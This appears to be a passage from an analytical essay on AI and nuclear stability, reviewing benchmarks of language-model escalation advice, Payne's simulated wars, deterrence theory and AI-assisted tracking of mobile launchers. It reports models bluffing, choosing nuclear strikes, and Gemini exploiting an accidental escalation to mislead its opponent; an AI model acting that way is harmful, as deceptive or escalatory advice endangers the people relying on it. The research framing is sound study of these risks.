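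Models can also be more aggressive, not just gentler, when they speak for America. In an earlier benchmark, Jensen and other colleagues tested seven models on 400 general foreign-policy scenarios. According to Elbaum and Panter, those models were most aggressive when they played the United States or the United Kingdom.

A government that asks a model only for advice to itself always names the same country in the prompt, so the effect of changing the country matters more when its staff ask the model to play an adversary. If a model chooses nuclear options three times as often for North Korea as for the United States in the same position, an American exercise that used the model would have a more dangerous opponent. The benchmark tested recommendations, not predictions of what a state would do, so this use needs a separate test.

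The researchers also varied how the escalation scenarios described the danger. One version added two sentences saying that the situation threatened the state's survival and that some people were arguing for a strategic nuclear strike. Compared with no added text, this raised DeepSeek's nuclear-option rate from 15.8 to 24.0 percent, GPT-5.2's from 12.8 to 17.0 and GLM's from 20.9 to 25.0. For the other five models, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Another version mentioned a tactical strike instead, and only DeepSeek's rate clearly rose.

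These effects are smaller than those of the country, but DeepSeek's rate still rose by half. Whether that is a fault depends on which sentence caused it. The first describes a threat to the state's survival, which is a reason to consider stronger action, while the second reports only that somebody favours a strike. The researchers always added both sentences together, so we cannot tell from their results which one raised the rate. If it was the second, quoting an aggressive adviser in a briefing could push the model towards a strike, and the leader would then hear the adviser's opinion again as the model's advice.

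All the prompts were in English, and the language may also affect the advice. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by R. Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

### What the five options left out

A real adviser could recommend something not on the list, such as a private message to the adversary or a request for more information. To see how much the fixed options distorted the results, Jensen and colleagues reran 17 prompts with "none of the above" as an extra choice and asked for an alternative whenever a model picked it.

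The models rejected the listed options in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control. Those 14 answers all proposed cooperating under conditions, which the original yes-or-no question had excluded. The finding that Gemini and GLM usually reject arms control may therefore be partly a finding that they reject arms control that comes without conditions.

On escalation, the alternatives mostly combined listed options, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The two experts who had written the scenarios compared all 40 alternatives, from every domain, with the models' usual answers. At least one expert judged the alternative closest to the usual answer in 28 cases, and both did in only 20. Of the 12 alternatives that neither expert judged closest to the usual answer, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force. The list of options does not seem to explain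 the nuclear answers on escalation, though this conclusion rests on only 64 answers.

### Models that lead states in a simulated war

A game played over several turns can show what happens when the other side responds, which a single question cannot. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games with 329 turns in all.

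On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced a move (the signal) and chose its actual move (the action). The two could differ, so a model could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time and saw each other's choices only afterwards. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities.

Payne also built accidents into the simulation. Whenever a side chose a nuclear-level action, even a warning, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more severe. Only that side learned that the change was an accident, so the escalation looked deliberate to its opponent.

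At least one side used nuclear signalling in every game, and both sides did in 95 percent of them. Payne reports that 95 percent of the games reached tactical nuclear use and 76 percent reached threats against cities. Claude crossed the threshold for tactical use in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent.

The figures for nuclear use may be a little too high. Payne's scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above an actual strike on a military target, so a side that only made the threat could be counted as having used nuclear weapons. He mentions three such threats made without an earlier nuclear strike. Even so, these models used nuclear weapons in most of their wars, and their threats seldom worked. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions, most of them short of use.

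All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, when the simulation raised its less extreme actions to the top of the scale. An opponent would have had no way to distinguish these accidents from deliberate choices. Payne's main text makes clear that GPT-5.2 did not choose all-out war, although some of his footnotes say it did.

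Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games, and the models sometimes tried to take advantage of their own accidents. After one of them, Gemini reasoned that its opponent must now think it more reckless than it was, and decided to use that impression to secure its gains. A real government that followed such advice would leave a dangerous misunderstanding in place.

Signals also did not reliably predict actions. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time at low levels of conflict, but in the middle range, where nuclear moves begin, it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time.

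### GPT-5.2 with and without a deadline

In Payne's study, GPT-5.2 was restrained in scenarios without a deadline and lost all four of its games against the other models. In scenarios that ended after 12 to 20 turns, it won six of eight games. It crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in one of six appearances without a deadline, counting both sides of a game against itself, and in all eight with a deadline. In the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, its stated reasoning was that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but the alternative was certain defeat. It then ordered a limited nuclear strike and won.

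Twelve games is a small sample. If the six wins and six losses fell at random, all four games without a deadline would be losses about 3 percent of the time, so luck is unlikely to be the explanation but can't be ruled out.

A bigger difficulty is that the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories from those without. The scenarios without deadlines were about reputation and alliances. In one scenario with a deadline, the leader was told that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat meant the execution or imprisonment of the leaders, and all options had to be considered. A model that turned to nuclear weapons in these scenarios may have been reacting more to the story than to the deadline. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two, though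 he thinks the deadline is the better explanation.

The briefing did not fully determine how play went. In a game with the same warning of an enemy strike, Claude noted that the intelligence was only moderately reliable, began by pulling its forces back to their starting positions, and eventually won.

The rules also favoured force, because the side that took the more severe action gained territory and a large enough lead ended the game. This makes it less surprising that, as Payne also found, no model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list. Real leaders make concessions partly because they can lose more in a war than they could win, and the models had no cities or voters to lose.

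Despite these objections, the results suggest that a model's score in one setting is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the scenarios without a deadline would have judged it cautious. So would anyone who had relied on the benchmark, where it chose nuclear use in fewer than one answer in 10,000. The difference between the two studies' results is far larger than any difference between models within the benchmark.

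### Settings and instructions that reduce escalation

Language models became a worry in this field largely because of a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. They had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run eight imaginary countries through a 14-day crisis with 27 possible actions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all the models in the study escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and that most occasionally turned to violent or nuclear action, although peaceful actions were more common.

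Elbaum and Panter rebuilt this war game to test whether an ordinary user could make the models escalate less. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be harder to steer away from escalation. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack, and they ran the game ten times under each condition.

| Condition | Average escalation score | Change |
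|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, standard instructions | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Instruction to balance goals and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

A 50-word summary of research on escalation helped much less, lowering the score by about 8 percent. Nuclear actions disappeared with the instruction to think about de-escalation, but they had been rare without it, at 0.08 per country per game, or about six in the ten games.

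Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment shows that some of the alarming behaviour came from careless use, but it also shows how easily a few words change the advice. If one sentence can make a model half as aggressive, another could presumably make it more aggressive, and the commander who reads the memo may not know which sentence the staff used.

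Lowering the temperature does not always help either. It makes rare answers rarer, which helps when the dangerous answer is the rare one, as it was in this game. But if a model recommends a nuclear threat in 60 percent of runs, it might recommend the threat nearly every time at a very low temperature. The advice would then look firm, and users would no longer see the uncertainty that the other 40 percent of runs had revealed.

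The study also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. Less escalation is better only if the leader's goal is to limit it even if that means losing whatever else is at stake. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 showed restraint and kept violence down, but it lost every contest with another model.

### From an experiment to a real briefing

In these experiments models led imaginary countries or chose from a list. No official received their advice, and no one could ask a follow-up question. A real official might dismiss a nuclear recommendation at once, or a staff officer might delete it before the official saw it. The West Point experiment showed how cadets treat advice from AI, but that advice was about identifying an aircraft. Jensen and colleagues call for research on whether the models' tendencies change what people decide.

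Developers have also replaced the models in Rivera and colleagues' study several times, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 now have successors. A military system would differ from all of these models because it would have its own instructions, documents and tools. The percentages in the tables are therefore not forecasts of what a system in a command post would recommend.

The sensitivity is more likely to carry over than any particular rate. It appeared in studies from 2024 to 2026, in both single questions and long games, and in models from different developers. It also comes partly from the way language models produce text. Newer models may be steadier, but a buyer would have to test that on the finished system. Tests can reveal dangerous answers but can't rule them out, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* states that no method can yet verify whether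 an advanced model's decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation.

Staff could still borrow the benchmark's methods. They could put each important question to the system many times, change the order of the options and remove loaded sentences, then show the commander the distribution of answers instead of a single recommendation. The runs can take place at the same time, so this would add little delay even in a crisis. If 14 of 20 runs advised waiting and six advised a nuclear threat, the commander could not conclude from the split which advice was right, because all the runs would share any errors in the model. But the commander would know that the system's answers were divided, which a single recommendation would not show.

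## What if neither side knows how far the other relies on AI?

A commander who doubts his own language model can ask it the same question twenty times and compare the answers, but he cannot test the adversary's software this way and may not even know whether the adversary has any. Akiyama described two black boxes. The first is the machine whose reasoning its own user cannot follow. The second is the rival's policy on AI, which covers which steps of a decision the rival leaves to software and how readily its officers act on the output. Akiyama expected ignorance of this policy to increase mistrust between adversaries, and thought that even the prospect of better AI on the other side could affect a leader's calculations.

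### Reading a move that a machine may have prompted

Suppose satellites show a rival's bombers leaving their main bases for scattered airfields. The rival's leader may have ordered this to prepare an attack, or to warn the other side not to attack. A planning system may have misclassified an exercise and recommended the move to a tired staff, who approved it. A software fault may have sent the order. The satellite images would look the same in every case. Similarly, in Payne's simulated wars, only the side that had an accident knew it was an accident.

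An example with invented numbers shows how much information is lost. Suppose a leader who plans to attack disperses the bombers in 80 percent of crises, and a leader with no such plan does so in 10 percent. If an observer thought the two equally likely beforehand, seeing a dispersal would raise the chance of an attack plan to 89 percent. If software also triggered a dispersal in 30 percent of crises, whatever the leader wanted, the bombers would disperse in 86 percent of crises with an attack plan and 37 percent of those without one. Seeing a dispersal would then raise the chance of an attack plan to only 70 percent.

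The lower figure may help, because a leader who suspects that software prompted the rival's move has a reason to telephone before responding. But it also weakens deliberate warnings. If a state disperses its bombers to show that it will defend an ally, the rival may attribute the move to software and ignore it. An observer who doesn't know whether the rival has such software can't tell whether 89 or 70 percent is the right figure. Zatsepina, drawing on James Johnson's work, notes that AI's effect on escalation depends less on its technical capacity than on how others perceive its purpose. States that already define deterrence differently may perceive that purpose very differently.

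### Why the two sides can't simply ask

War costs both sides, so there should usually be a settlement both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops rational leaders from finding it. In his example, two states divide $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each, and any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both than war. If each is certain it would win, war seems worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 can satisfy both.

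AI could produce a disagreement of this kind. With Fearon's numbers, no split is acceptable to both sides once their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140 percent. If two governments each believed that secret software had raised their chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent, their estimates would add up to 150 percent, although they couldn't both be right. Hardly anyone expects to win a nuclear war in this sense, but a nuclear crisis may start as a territorial dispute that each side thinks it could win with conventional forces.

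Fearon argues that lack of information cannot explain a war by itself, because rational leaders could share what they know. They hold back because they want good terms as well as peace. A state may exaggerate its strength or willingness to fight to win concessions. It may also conceal its strength if revealing it would help the other side counter it or would spoil a first strike. Fearon shows with a formal model that a statement does not change the risk of war if a state can make it without risk or sacrifice. If tough talk earned better treatment, every state would talk tough, and the listener would learn nothing from it.

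A government gains by saying that a human makes every decision about its nuclear forces, whether it means it or has quietly let software do most of the work, so a rival learns little from the statement. Fearon adds that states can make their statements more believable by backing them with actions that a bluffing state would be less willing to take, such as mobilising troops or signing an alliance. It is hard to think of an equivalent for restraint with software, because a rival's satellites can't see whether a state has banned an AI tool from its warning centre.

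Fearon's theory assumes that governments know their own secrets. AI may make matters worse than the theory allows, because a government that has lost track of its analysts' use of language models might honestly give a wrong answer about how far it relies on AI.

Two states could stay at peace for decades even if neither knew how far the other relied on AI. According to *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, his conditions for war are necessary but not sufficient, and explaining why a particular war broke out is much like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

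### When waiting looks more dangerous than striking

How ignorance could lead to an attack is easier to see with another invented example. State A fears that state B's software will report an attack that isn't happening and that B will launch its missiles in response. If A waits and B launches, A loses 100. If A waits and B doesn't launch, A loses nothing. If A strikes first, it loses 60, because it destroys some of B's missiles but not all. Let *p* be the chance that B launches on a machine's error:

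expected loss from waiting = 100 × *p*

A state that minimises its expected loss will strike first once *p* is above 0.6.

To estimate *p*, A has to guess how much B relies on AI. Suppose A puts the chance of a mistaken launch during this crisis at 10 percent if B relies on AI lightly and 80 percent if B relies on it heavily. The 80 percent figure is far higher than any evidence supports, but the example can't reach the threshold without a figure that large.

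| A's estimate that B relies heavily on AI | Chance of a mistaken launch | Expected loss from waiting | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10 | Wait |
| 50% | 45% | 45 | Wait |
| 75% | 62.5% | 62.5 | Strike first |

A single unusual event could move A from the second row to the third. If a sudden dispersal at night is three times as likely when B relies heavily on AI, seeing one raises A's estimate of the chance that B does from 50 to 75 percent. A now has a reason to attack, even though B's intentions have not changed. B's leader may have ordered the dispersal personally, purely as a precaution, and B may not use AI at all.

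B can make the same calculation about A. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) analyses the idea that a modest initial chance of attack grows through a "multiplier" effect, because each side fears what the other fears. Schelling wanted to know whether two rational players who understood this predicament could still fall victim to it.

In this example they can. In the row where A puts the chance of a mistaken launch at 45 percent, A waits. Suppose A also thinks that, if B's software makes no mistake, there is a 30 percent chance that B will strike anyway out of fear of A. The total chance of an attack is then 45 percent plus 30 percent of the remaining 55, or 61.5 percent, and A strikes first. If A had been sure that B relied on AI only lightly, it would have waited until it put the chance of a strike out of fear above about 56 percent, but its doubts about B's software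 lower that threshold to 27 percent. If B can follow this reasoning, it has more reason to fear A than before.

The model leaves out a great deal. It gives A only two choices, but a real government could also telephone, put its own forces on alert or wait ten more minutes for better data. It also distinguishes a 62.5 percent chance from a 60 percent chance, though no leader could estimate the odds that precisely. The most important simplification concerns A's losses if it strikes first. If B has submarines that A cannot find, those losses might be 95 instead of 60, and A would wait unless it thought a mistaken launch was almost certain.

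A sensible government would also not assume even odds about its rival's reliance on AI. Horowitz points out that leaders want to control any escalation themselves and militaries want weapons that work, so both have reasons not to hand nuclear decisions to software. He expects states that trust their second-strike capability to take fewer risks with AI, and thinks more vulnerable ones, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation. He also says there is no evidence yet to settle how AI affects stability. His argument makes the third row of the table unlikely between two states with large, well-hidden forces. It is less reassuring about a state that fears losing its few missiles, which a rival may also have a better chance of destroying in a first strike.

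### Software that no one can count

States have long checked each other's missile forces by counting. Satellites can photograph silos and the launch tubes of submarines in port, and the count will probably still be right a month later. Software is not visible in satellite images, and engineers can copy it in minutes and change it the day after an inspection. How much a state relies on a program also depends on what officers do with its output, which may be one input among many in one command post and all but settle the decision in another. Akiyama concluded that verifying how AI functions inside weapon systems would be neither possible nor credible.

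Letting inspectors examine the software would create a new danger. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, think states are highly unlikely to share the source code of an automated launch system, for fear that the enemy would find a weakness in it. The same fear applies to warning software, because an inspector who learned what it treats as an attack would also learn how to hide or fake one. Inspectors also could not tell from the code alone how a learning system behaves, since that depends on its training data and the questions staff ask it.

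Inspectors might not know where to look, because the same data centre could serve both a bank and a general staff. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), which concerns non-nuclear command and control, notes that civilian companies own much of the computing and telecommunications infrastructure that armed forces use.

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, or Dead Hand, shows how long uncertainty about a rival's use of automation can last. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a system that used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and the communications link to the leadership was dead, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. Horowitz reports that experts still disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. The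 disagreement persists even though Perimeter used far simpler technology than machine learning and researchers have had decades to study it.

Governments also have reasons to obscure how far they rely on AI. A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may exaggerate its reliance on machines so that its rival believes retaliation would follow automatically. Another may hide its reliance to avoid looking reckless or revealing which system an attacker could feed false data. Because some states have reason to exaggerate and others to hide, outsiders don't know whether to adjust a state's claims up or down.

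Akiyama's conclusion may still be too strong. Schwartz and Horowitz mention human sources and electronic intercepts, which could help a government judge whether a rival's claims about automation are true. A defector from a warning centre might reveal more about how officers treat their software than the source code would. But such knowledge is patchy and goes out of date, and a government without it may assume the worst. Akiyama repeats Paul Scharre's warning that belief in an AI race could push states to deploy unsafe systems, regardless of who is ahead.

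### Are automated nuclear threats more credible?

Exaggerating one's reliance on machines makes sense only if it changes how a rival behaves. The experiment with British politicians and citizens, in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens NATO, comes closest to testing this. The 2025 paper by Schwartz and Horowitz describes three studies. In each, participants first read a warning from Vladimir Putin that told NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. They then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning. In one version humans kept control of the launch, and in the other Russia's AI would launch automatically when its sensors detected NATO's missiles or aircraft.

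In the first study, run in September 2023, 800 British citizens read the vague warning and one of the two explicit threats. Those who read the automated version put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read the human-controlled one. Twenty percent of the automated-threat group strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group.

The wording may have contributed to the effect, because it said that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for a second study of about 1,060 citizens in February 2024, since a real system might let a human override it. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but it no longer made them significantly more willing to back down.

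In October 2024, 117 members of parliament took part in the third study. They read both explicit threats, in random order.

| Average answer of members of parliament | Vague warning | Nuclear threat under human control | Automated nuclear threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses nuclear weapons if NATO defies it | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying Russia, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
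| Chance that Russia uses nuclear weapons by mistake | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation did not significantly change the politicians' estimates of how likely nuclear use was, whether deliberate or mistaken, but it made them about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying Russia. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer. Or they may have thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. If the first suggestion is right, automation can frighten a government without making nuclear use seem more likely, but the study tested neither suggestion.

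All three studies concern automated launch, so they apply only indirectly to partial AI support. A leader who uses AI to sort warning data still decides whether to launch and can be persuaded not to. Schwartz and Horowitz leave the effects of automating early warning and targeting to later research.

The studies also remove the doubt a real government would have, by telling participants that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on. In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a claim of automation could work even if the rival only half believed it. That is plausible, but they did not test it. If the effect on the politicians shrank in proportion to their belief, a claim they thought 30 percent likely to be true would move support by about 3 points instead of 9.

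### Whether uncertainty also deters

Not knowing what a rival's machines might do could also make a government more careful. Schelling (1980) has a chapter on "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance" in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Schwartz and Horowitz retell his example of two mountain climbers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die, but one can move closer to the edge, where he might slip, and the other may give in to get him back. A rival whose software might do something nobody ordered is a little like the climber at the edge. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* argues more generally that anything that causes caution or apprehension may deter.

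The British studies give this reply only limited support. In the first, 35 percent of participants thought nuclear use likely after the vague warning and 56 percent after an explicit threat, while support for defying Russia fell from 54 to 45 percent. Being vague about nuclear use therefore deterred less than being clear, but the studies did not vary uncertainty about who or what would make the decision.

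A more serious problem is that a threat deters only if the other side can stay safe by complying. The climber's partner can end the danger by giving in, but a state that fears a mistaken launch cannot, because faulty software may report an attack however peacefully that state behaves. Participants in the first study seem to have recognized this, since they thought a mistaken nuclear launch while NATO respected every Russian condition was over 13 percentage points more likely when the threat was automated.

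The earlier calculation ignored that automation can also make a first strike less attractive. If B's machines would launch whatever survived, A might lose 90 instead of 60 by striking first. If A puts the chance of heavy reliance at 75 percent, its expected loss from striking rises to 82.5, while its expected loss from waiting is still 62.5, so A now waits. Uncertainty about AI can therefore restrain A or provoke it, depending on what A thinks the software would do. A system like Perimeter, which reacts only after a nuclear explosion, mainly increases the expected loss from a first strike, while software that prompts a launch on warning mainly makes waiting more dangerous.

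B therefore wants A to believe that B's retaliation is certain and that B's machines never cause a launch by mistake. Every nuclear-armed state wants its rivals to believe this, whatever its software does, so by Fearon's argument A has little reason to take B's word for it.

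## Does seeing more of the other side's forces make a crisis safer?

States that worry about losing their silo missiles in a first strike also put missiles on trucks or in submarines and move them around. These weapons are safe as long as the other side can't find them, but AI might help it find them. Horowitz concludes that AI's effect on stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capability. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who study technology and security, argued in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that AI can't give one state complete dominance while its rivals can still retaliate.

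### How AI could help find hidden weapons

The search for a mobile launcher produces far more pictures than people can examine. According to *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024), the company Planet has 21 small satellites that can together photograph a given place six times a day, and more than 150 smaller ones that photograph the whole Earth daily. A neural network could compare each image with examples of launchers and pass the likely matches to an analyst. Other software could link sightings into a track and check it against radio signals from the same area.

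Cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they get about 30 percent of the time over land. Radar also works at night and through cloud. One type uses the satellite's motion to build a detailed image of the ground, and another detects moving vehicles because their motion changes the frequency of the echo.

The cost of radar satellite coverage has fallen much less than the cost of the satellites. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied large radar satellites that would have cost about $1 billion per additional satellite. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small ones for $5–10 million, but each covers about a hundredth of the area. Without adjusting for inflation, the cost of covering a given area has therefore fallen by half at most. Fetter and Sankaran still think that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

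Navies search for submarines mainly by listening, and AI might pick out the faint sound of a submarine's machinery from the noise of the sea. McGuire told ChinaTalk that separating signal from noise is AI's whole advantage.

For years, governments have been interested in finding each other's mobile missiles. DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program*, a summary of a 2018 Reuters report, describes secret American research on using AI to anticipate missile launches and track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) found that the United States, China and Russia were sharply increasing investment in this search.

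### Why the same picture can calm or frighten

Two states in a dispute may each suspect the other of preparing an attack. If each can see that the other's launchers are still in their garrisons, neither has to assume that an attack is coming. Fetter and Sankaran expect better observation to make it easier to check the number and status of nuclear forces and compliance with arms control treaties.

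Rhombus Power, an American company that sells AI forecasts to governments, claims to have eased a flare-up between India and Pakistan. According to The New Republic, company officials said they had shown that activity at Pakistani bases was not nuclear preparation, though it could have been mistaken for it. The company is describing its own product, but this is the kind of benefit supporters have in mind.

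If the satellites show the launchers starting to leave their garrisons, a state that believes war is coming may think this is its last chance to destroy them. Fetter and Sankaran warn that this could tempt it to attack even if it couldn't track the launchers once they had dispersed.

An arms control inspector mainly needs to know how many missiles a country has, while an attacker needs to know where they were within the last few minutes. Monitoring could therefore improve a good deal without threatening anyone's missiles, but satellites that provided continuous coverage would help both inspectors and attackers.

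Equal gains from AI are reassuring only if enough weapons on both sides would still survive an attack. If two states could each find and destroy the other's launchers within minutes, both would have a reason to strike before losing their own. People who expect AI to be stabilising often assume that all sides will gain equally, but equal gains alone would not remove this danger.

If one state improves its detection first, its rival may fear that it can no longer retaliate. The rival could respond by dispersing its forces, building more weapons, raising its alert level or planning to fire earlier. An agreement to leave each other's retaliatory forces alone would help, and Vaddi can imagine one for submarines in calmer times. But he points out that American strategy also includes attacking an enemy's nuclear forces in a war, so the United States would want to stay ahead in detection.

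### How many launchers would survive

Let *p* be the chance that an attacker destroys any one launcher, and *n* the number of launchers. If the outcomes are independent, meaning that the fate of one launcher has no bearing on the others, then:

chance that none survives = *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*

| Launchers | Chance of destroying each | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
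|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 20 | 99% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 200 | 90% | 20 | practically zero |
| 200 | 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 200 | 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

A state with 20 launchers loses most of its security when *p* rises from 90 to 99 percent, because the attacker then has an 82 percent chance of destroying them all. A state with 200 launchers is about as safe at 99 percent as the smaller state was at 90, and the attacker would need to reach 99.9 percent to have the same 82 percent chance against it. The same improvement in tracking therefore endangers small arsenals more.

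Building more launchers helps, but it helps less as tracking improves. If *p* is 90 percent, going from 20 to 40 launchers cuts the chance that none survives from 12 percent to 1.5 percent. If *p* is 99 percent, it cuts that chance only from 82 percent to 67 percent.

The attacker must find a launcher and then hit it, so *p* is the product of those two probabilities. If each is 95 percent, *p* is about 90 percent. For *p* to reach 99 percent, both have to be about 99.5 percent, so better AI can't make up for unreliable missiles.

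If the attacker uses one AI model to look for every launcher, the outcomes may not be independent. In an extreme case, the model has a 90 percent chance of finding all 20 launchers and a 10 percent chance of finding none, perhaps because the defender has discovered a disguise that defeats it. On average two launchers still survive, but the chance that none survives is 90 percent, compared with 12 percent if the outcomes were independent.

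Mobile launchers may also be only part of the problem. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) lists three tasks an attacker would have to complete at the same time: preventing a launch on warning, destroying all the submarines and destroying all the mobile launchers. If the attacker had an 82 percent chance of success against the launchers and a 90 percent chance at each of the other two tasks, its chance of succeeding at all three would be about 66 percent, leaving about a one in three chance of nuclear retaliation.

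Only a desperate attacker would accept an 18 percent chance that some of the defender's missiles survive. But the defender may focus on the 82 percent chance of losing its entire missile force and want to do something about it.

### What makes tracking difficult

Image recognition works best when trained on many examples. Fetter and Sankaran mention AlexNet, an early image-recognition network trained on 1.28 million pictures. Nobody has a comparable collection of pictures of a rival's launchers as they would look in wartime, because states may not practise with all their camouflage and decoys in peacetime. An attacker might learn to recognise them during a long conventional war, but would probably not have time to do so just before a nuclear war.

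An experimental US Air Force program trained to find a single missile viewed at a slant failed when its developers tested it on several missiles viewed from almost directly above. It was right about 25 percent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 percent. If planners used the 90 percent figure in the calculation above, they would expect two of 20 launchers to survive, when about 15 would.

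That test dates from 2021, and image recognition has improved since then, but searching a whole country still requires extremely high accuracy. Fetter and Sankaran cite an estimate that a program that mistook only 0.01 percent of other vehicles for launchers could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one, which implies about a million other vehicles per launcher. At that rate, an attacker trying to destroy 20 launchers would have to strike or rule out about 2,000 false targets.

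The defender can make the search harder. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose launcher looked like an ordinary lorry, and hundreds of thousands of lorries used Soviet roads. AI can also help the defender hide, for example by generating realistic radio traffic for decoy transmitters. Fetter and Sankaran think a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of these decoys for each real transmitter.

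A launcher may also move between detection and attack. If it drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a missile arrives 30 minutes after the last sighting, the launcher could be up to 20 kilometres away, somewhere in an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. Cutting the delay to 10 minutes shrinks the area to about 140 square kilometres. AI may therefore help more by shortening the delay than by improving recognition.

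Submarines are even harder to find. A shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres at the surface, which a radar satellite might detect if the attacker already knew where to look. A submarine moving at five knots at a depth of 100 metres raises no detectable waves. Very sensitive magnetic sensors might one day detect a submarine from several kilometres away, but American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres and still reach targets in Russia. If each sensor covered a five-kilometre radius, watching the whole area would take almost four million sensors.

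### How far tracking has come

Recent wars have shown that mobile and dispersed forces can be vulnerable. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, written after Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025, reports an Israeli claim to have destroyed 120 missile launchers, a third of Iran's force. Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves of retaliation, but only tens in later waves.

Destroying a third of the launchers would be far too few against a nuclear-armed state, since about 13 of 20 would survive. CSIS attributes the result to precision strikes, years of intelligence work, and drones that Israel had smuggled into Iran. The campaign is therefore evidence that an attacker can hunt launchers, but it doesn't show how much AI contributes.

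CSIS also simulated an American nuclear strike on China, adapting a 2020 model by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang. China is building about 350 new missile silos, but because silos cannot move, no more than two or three of their missiles would survive the strike even if every silo were loaded. In the 2030s, at most 22 mobile launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads would survive if the force was on high alert, and far fewer if it was not.

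These numbers depend on assumptions about Chinese practice and on American surveillance continuing to improve. CSIS nevertheless considers such an attack very difficult. The United States would have to keep many warheads in reserve against Russia, some of its conventional missiles could not reach the silos, and its aircraft might not control the skies over the launchers. Thirty warheads could also devastate American cities.

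Fetter and Sankaran conclude that technologically advanced and determined states can still offset any new weaknesses in their nuclear forces. The two former officials who spoke to ChinaTalk in 2026 disagree about submarines. Vaddi does not think AI is close to making the oceans transparent, although he says even a 10 percent increase in risk might change how the United States deploys its forces. McGuire thinks the United States can't count on hiding its submarines for even the next five to ten years. He gives no technical evidence for that estimate, and the size of the ocean supports Vaddi's view for now.

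CSIS describes China's submarines as far noisier than American or Russian ones and expects that, in a crisis, they would have to stay in protected waters from which their missiles can't reach most of the United States. Better listening would therefore threaten China sooner than it would threaten the United States.

### Conventional AI that affects nuclear forces

AI that is not part of nuclear command can still threaten nuclear forces. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that new non-nuclear technologies may achieve effects that once required nuclear weapons, which could encourage states to strike first. One example is a program that helps a conventional air force find missile launchers. The United States might use such a program against Chinese regional missiles during a war over Taiwan, and some of those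 missiles might be able to carry nuclear warheads. Fetter and Sankaran warn that Chinese leaders could interpret such attacks as the start of a strike on their nuclear force.

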